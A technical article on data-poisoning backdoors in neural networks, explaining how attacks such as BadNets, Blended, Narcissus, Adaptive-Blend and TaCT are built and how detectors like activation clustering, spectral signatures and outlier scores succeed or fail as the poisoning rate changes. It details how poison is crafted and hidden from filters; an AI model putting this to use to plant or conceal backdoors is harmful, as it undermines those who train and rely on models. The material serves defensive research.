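# Defences against data-poisoning backdoors in neural networks and how they vary with the poisoning rate

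## Backdoors planted by poisoned data and the meaning of the poisoning rate

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor classifies ordinary photographs about as well as similar classifiers without one, but it assigns photographs that contain the trigger to a target class chosen in advance by an attacker. The attacker can plant the backdoor by altering some of the training examples, without modifying the network directly. This is called data poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned.

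Researchers published the first attacks of this kind in 2017 and the first defences a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences. Some of these methods filter the training data or change how training runs. Others work on the trained network by removing neurons, training it further on trusted examples, or reconstructing the trigger. Raising the poisoning rate can make a defence more or less effective. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks at five poisoning rates. On the image set CIFAR-10, data filtering usually became less effective at stopping attacks as the rate rose. Further training on clean examples also became less effective at first, but then became much more effective at higher rates.

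### Making a dirty-label backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the simplest attack in *BadNets*, and it is still called by that name. They tested it on handwritten digits and road signs. Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equal classes.

Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify any image containing a trigger as "airplane". The attacker takes 500 training images from the other nine classes (dogs, trucks, frogs and so on) and pastes the same small patch, the trigger, into each one. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses a checkerboard in the lower right corner. The attacker then relabels all 500 images as "airplane", puts them back among the other 49,500, and does nothing else. Whoever trains on the set follows the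 usual procedure and adjusts the network until its errors on the 50,000 examples are as small as possible.

The backdoor forms because the 500 images have nothing in common with airplanes, and little in common with each other except the patch. The network can fit their labels most easily by learning to associate the patch with "airplane". It learns the ordinary task from the untouched images. After training, the attacker can paste the patch on a new picture of a dog and the network will classify it as an airplane.

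The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned in this way, Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94.5% on ResNet-18, a standard image network. Wu and colleagues trained a close relative of that network on unpoisoned data and measured a clean accuracy of 93.7%, so a user who checks only clean accuracy has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

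An ASR test should leave out images that already belong to the target class, since a perfect classifier would put them there anyway. Even then, a model trained without poison can have an ASR slightly above zero, because its occasional ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which proposes a defensive training procedure, reports an ASR of 0.66% on CIFAR-10 with no poisoned data. Some benchmarks combine ASR and clean accuracy into a single score, which creates other problems.

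### The other attacks

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that it changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Three other dirty-label attacks appear often in the literature on defences, and they differ mainly in their triggers.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blended, which mixes a whole second picture, k, faintly into the image x to produce αk + (1 − α)x. A common choice is a Hello Kitty cartoon with α = 0.2. SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, uses a neural network to write a different invisible watermark into each image. WaNet warps the image very slightly, as if stretching a rubber sheet, and adds no pattern.

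Anyone who looks through dirty-label data will find trucks labelled "airplane". Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by altering only images that belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. They are harder to carry out because an airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane, so the network can learn the label from the wings and sky without relying on the patch. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *NARCISSUS* that stamping an arbitrary trigger on target-class images fails on CIFAR-10 until about 70% of the class carries it.

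Three attacks get around this in different ways. SIG adds a sinusoidal pattern to the entire image. The label-consistent attack (LC) first damages the natural features, for instance with small adversarial perturbations that make the airplane hard to recognise, and then adds a patch that is easier to learn. Narcissus, by Zeng and colleagues, optimises the trigger to be a very strong sign of the target class. The attacker needs examples from that class and some loosely related public images, but no access to the rest of the training set.

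### Rate, count and target-class share

Abad and colleagues write the poisoning rate as M/N, with M altered examples in a training set of N. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, use the same fraction and specify that poisoned images replace their clean originals, which keeps the size of the set fixed. Gu and colleagues instead added stamped copies and left the originals in place, so their 10% setting makes poisoned images one eleventh of the enlarged set, or 9.1%. Min and colleagues ran the Adaptive-Blend attack with 150 relabelled images and another 150 that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. They give the rate as 0.3%, which counts only half of the altered images.

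These discrepancies are small. Reporting only the rate causes more confusion because it leaves out two other quantities, either of which may matter more to a given defence.

The number of poisoned examples at a given poisoning rate depends on the size of the training set. A rate of 1% means 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images. Some experiments fix the number of poisoned examples instead of the rate, including several on language models that use a fixed number of poisoned documents.

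The other is the target-class share, the fraction of the examples labelled with the target class that are poisoned. Many defences examine the data one class at a time, and for them this is the mixture that counts. Take a training set of N examples in K classes of equal size, and let the attacker poison pN examples from outside the target class. The target label then covers N/K genuine examples and pN poisoned ones, which gives a share of

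$$s = \frac{pN}{N/K + pN} = \frac{Kp}{1 + Kp}.$$

The result does not depend on the size of the dataset. The rate and the number of classes affect it only through their product, so ten times as many classes have the same effect as ten times the rate. The next table gives the result for the five rates that Wu and colleagues use, on three of their datasets.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
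|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 95% |

At a rate of 1%, a defender who opens the "airplane" folder of CIFAR-10 finds one poisoned image in eleven. At the same rate on CIFAR-100 half the folder is poison, and at 5% the genuine members of the class are a minority of one in six. A method that looks for a small odd group inside each class has a reasonable premise in the first case and a false one in the last. (If the attacker draws images from all classes, the target class included, the share comes out slightly higher: 53% instead of 50% for a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10.)

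The poisoned share of the target class also helps explain why some very small poisoning rates work. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in a face-recognition network by adding around 50 poisoned photographs to roughly 600,000 clean ones, a rate of about 0.008%. But the network had 1,283 people to tell apart, so for a person with an average number of photographs, 50 poisoned ones make up about a tenth of those labelled with that person's name. This share is similar to that in a 1% attack on CIFAR-10. In one variant, where the trigger was a single photograph with a little noise, five poisoned examples were enough.

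Clean-label attacks follow a different formula because the attacker alters examples already in the target class and adds none. The poisoned share of that class is Kp, which cannot exceed 100%, so the poisoning rate cannot exceed 1/K, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Min and colleagues note this limit for the label-consistent attack, and *Mellivora Capensis* notes it for SIG. This limit leaves gaps in published comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues set every attack to 5%, they could run the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 but on neither of their other datasets.

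When a clean-label attack poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, every training image of the target class carries the trigger, and no other image does. A network trained on such data might well learn not to classify an airplane as an airplane unless the trigger is present. Results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. Under the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored network classified 99% of a small clean set correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. A drop of seven points is about what one would expect if the network misclassified most clean images of one class in ten, although they give no breakdown by class. Defences tested against a clean-label attack at this rate are therefore applied to a model that is already noticeably less accurate on clean images.

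### Attackers and the rates they can reach

The poisoning rate an attacker can choose depends on their access to the training data. The weakest attacker is a contributor, whose images end up in a dataset that others assemble from many sources, such as the web or the users of a service. Zeng and colleagues assume this attacker when they limit Narcissus to 0.05% of the training set, which is 25 images, or 0.5% of the target class, in a set the size of CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues assume an insider on a data-collection team who can secretly add a few to a few tens of photographs, and they dismiss earlier poisoning work at rates around 20% as impractical. A contributor would find it hard to poison even 1% of a large dataset.

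Someone who publishes an entire dataset can poison as much of it as they like, but the risk that users will notice holds them back. For example, a dirty-label attack that poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 leaves half the images under one label mislabelled.

The strongest attacker builds the model. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer outsources training or downloads a finished network, and checks only its accuracy on held-out data. The attacker can poison any fraction of the training data, change the learning rate or batch size, or set the weights by hand. Nobody else sees the poisoned data, so poisoning rates of 10% to 30% are realistic, though an attacker with this much control has less need to poison the data.

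WaNet is hard to place in this division. Wu and colleagues class it among the attacks in which the attacker controls training, whereas Min and colleagues run it as a data-poisoning attack alongside BadNets. Min and colleagues had to lower the initial learning rate to a tenth of its usual value because the attack otherwise collapsed, and an attacker who supplied only data could not count on that change.

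### Attack success before any defence

A higher poisoning rate generally makes a backdoor stronger, up to a point. Min and colleagues measured the attack success rates (ASRs) below, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 before applying any defence.

| Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 92.5 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
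| SSBA | 50.2 | 79.5 | 97.4 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WaNet | 16.6 | 70.1 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| SIG | 93.8 | 92.7 | 99.4 | – | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | – | – | – |

Every attack in the table succeeds more than 96% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and higher rates make almost no difference. The attacks differ in how early their success levels off. BadNets has already levelled off at the lowest rate in the table, and 250 stamped images work as well as 15,000. SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers are subtle and vary from image to image, make most of their gains above 0.5%. The two clean-label rows stop at 5% because Min and colleagues did not run those attacks at 10%, and rates of 20% and 30% are impossible on this dataset.

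Beyond the plateau, adding more poison lowers clean accuracy without making the attack more successful. The clean accuracy of the BadNets model falls from 94.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 91.6% at 30%. The WaNet model's clean accuracy drops to 80.6% at 30%, low enough that a customer could reject the model. Gu and colleagues had already seen the same trade-off on handwritten digits, where errors on triggered images fell and errors on clean ones rose as the poisoned fraction grew.

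The relationship between poisoning rate and ASR depends on the dataset and the design of the attack, so no single rate counts as "low" everywhere. On CIFAR-100, where Min and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained network instead of using ResNet-18, SIG reached an ASR of only 40% at a rate of 1%. A poisoning rate of 1% is the maximum for a clean-label attack on that dataset, because it means poisoning every image in the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 86% for Narcissus at a rate of 0.05%, compared with 1.7% for earlier clean-label attacks. A stronger trigger can also raise the ASR without more poisoned images, as Wu and colleagues showed by using a larger patch for BadNets and a heavier blend for Blended.

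Results at low poisoning rates are also noisier. Researchers usually pick the images to poison at random, and Wu and colleagues observe that ASR can vary widely between draws. When they compared ways of selecting the images, the method made a clear difference at a rate of 1% but hardly any at 10%. This noise probably explains the small dip for SIG between 0.5% and 1% in the table above.

The attack success rate (ASR) after a defence is informative only when compared with the undefended ASR at the same poisoning rate. If a defence leaves WaNet with an ASR of 5% at every poisoning rate, it has lowered the ASR by 92 points at a rate of 10%, where the undefended ASR is 97%, but by only 12 points at a rate of 0.5%, where the undefended ASR is 17%.

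### What the defender holds

Defenders, like attackers, differ in how much access they have. A defender who has the dataset before training can inspect it and remove suspicious examples. This usually involves first training a throwaway network on the data and looking for examples on which the network behaves differently. A defender who controls the training run also has the data, and can track the loss of each example as it falls or change the training procedure to keep the network from learning the backdoor.

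The remaining defender has only a finished model and no access to its training data. Almost all methods for this defender need a clean defence set, a small collection of examples that the defender trusts. Min and colleagues allow 2% of the training data on CIFAR-10, which is 1,000 images, and Wu and colleagues allow 5%. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a finished model, and a third work during training. Methods that act only on the data before training are rare. Other methods screen inputs once the model is in use.

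The available defences depend on what the attacker controls. A victim who gathers the data and trains the network can use any of these defences against a contributor who slips a few images into a public dataset. When a malicious builder trains the network, the defender has only the finished model to work with. The attackers who can reach the highest poisoning rates are therefore often those whose data the defender never sees, so a data filter that works at a rate of 20% is useful mainly against someone who publishes a whole dataset.

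The defender does not know the poisoning rate in any of these positions. Zhang and colleagues state this in their threat model, and *Mellivora Capensis* calls knowledge of the rate impractical in real applications. Experimenters know the rate because they set it, so a defence with a threshold or removal quota tuned to the true rate relies on information that a real defender would lack.

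## Finding poisoned examples in the training set

Filtering a training set would be simplest before any training, but most triggers are too slight to stand out in the raw data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried to separate poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones using only their pixels. With 10% of each class poisoned, they sorted only 58.6% of the images correctly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, had no success with raw images either.

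Both groups therefore first trained a network on the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and then examined its features. These are the values that a late hidden layer computes for each image, which the network uses to predict the label. Nearly every training image with the trigger has the target label, so training gives the trigger a large effect on the features, even when it covers only one pixel. As a result, clean and poisoned images that are hard to separate by their pixels can have very different features. Most later filters also score examples using the features of a temporary network. The defender then discards that network and trains a new one from scratch on the remaining examples.

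### Activation clustering

A backdoored network classifies both a real airplane and a dog carrying the trigger as "airplane", but for different reasons. Activation clustering is used to detect that difference in the last hidden layer. After the first training run, the defender takes the examples one label at a time and uses independent component analysis to reduce their features, which may number in the thousands per image, to ten. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters by placing two centres so that examples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

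K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender must still decide whether either is suspect. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three tests. The one that takes the least computation compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. Another computes the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and treats the smaller cluster as poison if the score exceeds about 0.10 to 0.15. The test that takes the most computation trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the removed images. The cluster is judged to be poison if most of its images get a different label, for example if images labelled "airplane" are classified as dogs.

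With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean, and the results were nearly identical at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. The method also separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly on road signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

The size test becomes unreliable well before poison makes up half of a class, because some clean digit classes also split 70 to 30 between two clusters. A road-sign class with 30% poison split 71 to 29, and its silhouette score was 0.09, the same as when it was clean. Only the retraining test distinguished the poisoned class from the clean one. That test does not depend on which cluster is smaller, so in principle it could still work when most of a class is poison, but the experiments only poisoned up to a third of a class.

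### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. For every label, the defender computes the mean of the features and subtracts it from each example. Singular value decomposition then gives the top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the class varies most. An example with features h in a class with mean μ gets the score

$$\tau = \big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

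The defender sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the network.

The gap between clean and poisoned examples should be the largest source of variation in a poisoned class. Tran and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by adding cars labelled "cat" to the cat class. The top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

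Other papers still use the method, sometimes in altered form. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that read source code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for networks that many parties train jointly, uses the projection without squaring it and flags examples whose values are far above the average. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so this version also needs a way to decide whether high or low projections are suspicious.

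### How the signal changes with the poisoned share

Let e be the target-class share. Call the mean features of the clean and poisoned groups μ_C and μ_P, and let D = μ_P − μ_C be the gap between them. The mean of the whole class is

$$\mu=(1-e)\mu_C+e\mu_P=\mu_C+eD .$$

The poisoned group is therefore centred (1 − e)D from the class mean, and the clean group is centred −eD from it. The covariance of the class is the average covariance within the groups plus a term for the distance of each group from the mean:

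$$\Sigma=(1-e)\Sigma_C+e\Sigma_P+\big[(1-e)e^2+e(1-e)^2\big]DD^\top=(1-e)\Sigma_C+e\Sigma_P+e(1-e)DD^\top .$$

The poison adds a variance of e(1 − e)|D|² along the direction of D. This variance is close to zero when e is small and peaks at |D|²/4 when e is one half. The next table applies the formula to dirty-label attacks, with distances as multiples of |D|.

| Target-class share e | Rate on CIFAR-10 | Rate on CIFAR-100 | Added variance, e(1 − e) | Poisoned group to class mean | Clean group to class mean |
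|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 33% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.222 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 83% | – | 5% | 0.139 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 91% | – | 10% | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Suppose the clean images in the class have a variance of at most 1 in any direction, and the mean of the poisoned images is 5 away from the mean of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the poison adds a variance of 0.25. Unless D, the difference between the two means, lines up with a direction in which airplanes already vary, the top singular vector follows some ordinary difference between airplanes, and the scores have little to do with the trigger. At 1% the poison adds 2.1, so the top singular vector mostly follows D instead. Along it, the poisoned images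 are on average about 4.5 from the overall mean and the clean ones less than 0.5, so almost all the highest-scoring images are poisoned.

At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, the poison still adds 3.5 to the variance, so the defender finds the right direction easily. But the poisoned images now make up most of the class and pull its mean to within 0.8 of themselves, leaving the clean images 4.2 away. A rule that deletes the images with the highest scores therefore deletes clean images instead of poisoned ones. When exactly half the class is poisoned, the direction is clearest, but the squared score can't separate the two groups because both are equally far from the mean. The method works best when the poisoned share is large enough to reveal the direction but small enough that the poisoned images remain farther from the mean than the clean ones.

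The same quantity governs activation clustering. K-means looks for the split that puts the most variance between the clusters, and separating poison from clean puts e(1 − e)|D|² there. Cutting a bell-shaped clean class down the middle puts about 0.64 times its largest natural variance there. In the example above, k-means would therefore miss the poison at a share of 1% and find it at 5%. (Compressing the features also rescales them, which moves the crossover but leaves the dependence on e(1 − e).)

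Tran and colleagues turned the covariance argument into a guarantee. If e is below one half, neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

$$|D|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{e},$$

then some threshold on the score misses less than a fraction e of the poison and flags less than a fraction e of the clean examples. The required gap is about 25σ at a share of 1% and 4.2σ at one third. They chose the constant 6 for convenience, so only the trend matters. The guarantee also weakens as e grows, because it permits more errors. Near one half, a threshold that is wrong almost half the time would satisfy it.

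Their own experiments fall in the favourable range. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, which is 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. The filter worked better at the higher rate. In the hardest case, airplanes labelled "bird", it left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in place but only 7 of the 500. In most other cases it left fewer than ten. After retraining, the ASR was usually within about a percentage point of the ASR for a network trained on clean data.

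Zhang and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 for the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack, at a poisoning rate of 5%, which poisons exactly half of the target class. Spectral signatures flagged 40.5% of the poisoned images and 2.1% of the clean ones, or about 1,000 of each. If all the flagged images came from the target class, the defender would have done as well by picking images from that class at random.

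The same experiments tested spectral signatures on two forms of BadNets. In the first, all 2,500 poisoned images received one label and made up about a third of that class, and the method caught 71% of them. In the second, Zhang and colleagues gave each triggered image the label of the next class, so the poison made up about 5% of every class, and the method caught 99%. Part of the improvement came from deleting more images, because the filter flagged 10.6% of clean images in the second form and 2.4% in the first.

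### Removal budgets

Spectral signatures can fail at high poisoning rates even when every poisoned example scores above every clean one, because the defender decides in advance how many examples to delete, which may be too few. For example, a defender who expects at most 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 might delete the 750 highest-scoring images from each class. If the poisoning rate is 1% and the ranking is perfect, the defender removes all 500 poisoned images but also loses 7,000 clean ones, because the target class is unknown and the defender has to delete 750 images from every class.

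At a 5% poisoning rate, the target label has 2,500 poisoned images, and at least 1,750 remain after filtering. They make up 4.1% of the remaining images, so the filter has hardly weakened the attack. At 10%, at least 4,250 remain. Min and colleagues' figures showed that BadNets needs only 250 images for an ASR of 100% on this dataset, so deleting nine tenths of the poisoned images may still leave the backdoor intact. In Zhang and colleagues' test of BadNets at 5%, spectral signatures missed 29% of the poisoned images, or about 730. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the rise in ASR after both filters at higher poisoning rates to the larger number of poisoned examples that the filters miss.

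A larger budget solves this only up to a point. If the rule is to remove one and a half times the poisoned share from each class, the budget exceeds the whole class once that share passes two thirds, which happens at a poisoning rate of 2% on CIFAR-100. A defender who knew the true rate and followed the rule would delete every image under every label. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with the road-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes. They excluded spectral signatures from their comparison for single-target attacks on that dataset because the poisoned examples violate the method's assumptions. At their poisoning rate of 5%, poison would make up 68% of an average-sized class.

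Activation clustering doesn't cap the number of examples it removes. It deletes a whole cluster, however large, so choosing the wrong one causes large errors. Against the Blended attack at a 5% poisoning rate, it caught 2.3% of the poisoned images, fewer than 60, and flagged around 3,700 clean ones.

### Weak backdoors at low rates

So far we have treated the gap D as a constant, but it also depends on the poisoning rate. A network that sees few triggered images may learn the trigger only weakly, so D may shrink along with e. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes the activity of the most affected neurons, across several attacks, detectors and poisoning rates. This change had a correlation of 0.71 with detection quality, which they measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (50% is chance).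 When they cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% and also made the Blended trigger fainter, the average AUC of two detectors fell from about 98% to around 70%.

Their remedy is to strengthen the backdoor in the throwaway network. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

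In the reported measurements, this enlarged the response of the neurons most sensitive to the trigger and sometimes reduced the response of the others. It also spread out the clean examples, so the method rescales the features using 250 trusted images per class. Any feature-based detector can then use the rescaled features.

The experiments paired sharpness-aware training with five detectors, including SPECTRE, a 2021 successor to spectral signatures. SPECTRE estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust statistics, which a minority of outliers cannot shift far, and then flags examples that stand out against that estimate. The table gives the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that three of the detectors caught at a poisoning rate of 5%, with ordinary and sharpness-aware training.

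| Attack | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71 → 92 | 51 → 88 | 97 → 95 |
| Blended | 33 → 95 | 30 → 60 | 2 → 99 |
| SSBA | 80 → 90 | 37 → 73 | 99 → 97 |
| WaNet | 71 → 86 | 66 → 98 | 85 → 90 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 20 → 91 | 24 → 66 | 2 → 97 |
| TaCT | 42 → 46 | 36 → 79 | 100 → 100 |

SPECTRE did worse than the older method in most of these tests. Poison made up about a third of the target class in most of the tests, which may be too much for an estimator designed to withstand a small minority of poisoned examples. Sharpness-aware training helped all three detectors on average, but it also made activation clustering flag more clean images, with the share rising from 0.1% to 13.3% against BadNets.

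The largest gains came at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. At 0.1%, the detectors caught less than 60% of the poisoned examples on average, even with the new training. The average attack success rate at that rate of poisoning was 31.8%, so many of the attacks that escaped detection had not worked well. This low average is less reassuring for BadNets, which succeeds with very few poisoned images.

Unequal class sizes can also make the poison hard to detect. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, relabelled images from small classes as members of a large one. In one test on handwritten digits, they added 18 poisoned images to a class of about 6,000. The poisoning rate and the target-class share (the poisoned fraction of that class) were both 0.3%. With ten equal classes, the share would have been 3%. As they increased the largest class from 2 to 200 times the size of the others, the fraction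 of poison that activation clustering caught fell from 62% to 0.1%.

### Outliers in data without classes

Much training data has no class labels to sort by. CLIP, for example, trains one network to represent images and another to represent their captions, so that matching pairs end up close together. Its training sets come from the web. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reached an attack success rate of 100% in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* by poisoning only 0.01% of the CC3M dataset, or about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs they could download.

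They found the poison with general methods for detecting outliers. The defender draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measures how isolated each image is within it. The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares that distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)} .$$

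A value well above 1 means the image q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. DAO refines this method by raising each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill locally, known as the LID. The LID can also serve as a score.

These methods work better at low poisoning rates. At 0.01%, a batch usually contains at most one poisoned image, and its neighbours are all clean images some distance away. At higher rates, poisoned images begin to have other poisoned images as neighbours. Huang and colleagues varied the rate for a patch trigger and measured the AUC, in per cent.

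| Poisoning rate | k-dist | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 95.4 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 1.2 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |

SLOF and DAO fail at a 10% poisoning rate with the default of k = 16 nearest neighbours, but recover when k rises to 256. Huang and colleagues explain that a batch then holds about 205 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours can all be poisoned, but its 256 nearest cannot. This explanation is not quite complete, because k = 16 still worked almost perfectly at 5%, when a batch already holds about 100 poisoned images. In their other tests, they found little change in these scores between k = 16 and k = 256, so a defender could use the larger value throughout.

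LID, by contrast, has an AUC near zero when the poisoning rate is above 1%. The score still separates the two groups, but in the opposite order, with nearly every poisoned image scoring lower than nearly every clean one. A defender who knew the poisoning rate could reverse the ranking, but one who did not would delete clean images at 5% by using the same rule that finds poisoned images at 0.01%.

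The defender must still choose how many pairs to delete. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% with the highest DAO scores and retrained. The ASR of the patch attack fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. An attack that used three triggers with three targets still had an ASR of 15%. These attacks poisoned at most 0.1% of the data, so the defence deleted at least a hundred times as many pairs as were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the same deletion would remove all the poisoned pairs only if it removed no clean ones. Huang and colleagues argue that such rates are unrealistic for web data and cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset costs about $10 and 0.1% about $10,000.

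Some of the highest-scoring images in the unpoisoned dataset were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These 798 pictures made up 0.03% of the data. A trigger pattern reconstructed from a network trained on this data caused 92% of test images to match that caption, so the pictures appear to have created a backdoor without any attacker.

Detection was weaker for some combinations of network and trigger. Against a clean-label attack, the AUC fell from about 97% with the convolutional network ResNet-50 to around 70% with a vision transformer, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time. A defender can avoid part of this problem by filtering the data with one kind of network and training another kind on the filtered data.

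### The separability assumption and attacks on it

All of these methods assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the features of a network trained on both. If D is close to zero, no choice of e helps. Very small triggers were an early exception. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering fails on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues had already used spectral signatures to remove single-pixel attacks, so separability depends partly on where in the features the defender looks.

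In 2018 Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to hide poisoned examples, since the attacker does not control how the victim trains. Later attacks hid them by changing how triggered images are labelled. In an ordinary dirty-label attack, the trigger always indicates the target class, so the features of poisoned examples separate from those of clean ones. Adaptive-Blend keeps the correct labels on some triggered images, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the image. TaCT, the targeted contamination attack, relabels triggered images from one source class but leaves those from other classes correctly labelled, so the network learns to respond to the trigger only on images from the source class.

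The older filters miss most of the examples poisoned by Adaptive-Blend. In the table of results at 5% poisoning, activation clustering caught 2% of them and spectral signatures caught 20%. TaCT was hard to detect with spectral signatures but not with activation clustering. Sharpness-aware training raised the detection rates for Adaptive-Blend to 97% and 91% respectively, which suggests that the attack had narrowed the gap between poisoned and clean examples without closing it. However, that test used 2,500 poisoned images. Min and colleagues ran the same attack with 150 relabelled images, which would give a defender far less evidence to detect it.

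For CLIP, Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who also controls training and penalises the outlier scores of the poisoned images. This did not help the attacker avoid detection, and the AUC of SLOF rose slightly, from 99.9% to 100%. They explain that each poisoned image has to look ordinary among whichever other images the defender draws, which is hard for the attacker to arrange in advance.

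### A certified detector

RPP (randomized probability perturbation) tests how much an image's output probabilities change under noise, rather than comparing the image with the rest of its class. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to the image several times, records the largest change in any class's probability each time, and averages these changes to get a score. A trigger is a strong signal and usually survives noise, so poisoned images should have low scores. The defender also scores about 100 trusted clean images and flags any training image that scores below their 5th percentile.

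Lin and colleagues call the method certified and offer two guarantees, one of which limits how often clean images are flagged. If a fraction α of the n trusted images score below the threshold, a clean image is flagged with probability at most α + 1/(n + 1), or 6% with the settings above. This guarantee requires the trusted images and the clean training images to come from the same distribution. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, so the requirement cannot have held in all their tests. One possible reason is that the network has already fitted its training images, which would make its predictions for them unusually steady.

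The other guarantee concerns poisoned images, and it is much weaker than it looks. The theorem promises detection if the size of the trigger δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\big).$$

Here σ is the noise strength, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, p is the probability that the network gives the target class for the triggered image, and p̄_t is an upper bound on that probability for the same image with noise but no trigger. The theorem also assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image. In tests of four attacks, this was true of at least 99.6% of poisoned images.

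The problem is ζ, an upper bound on the poisoned image's own score. The printed proof assumes that the score is below ζ and derives the condition on the trigger size, so it shows that a low-scoring poisoned image must have a large trigger. A guarantee of detection needs the converse, that a large trigger forces a low score, which the proof does not establish. Lin and colleagues estimate ζ by the detection threshold, so assuming the bound already assumes that the image will be caught. The argument does show a limit of the method, which is that a trigger below the stated size escapes detection under the same assumptions.

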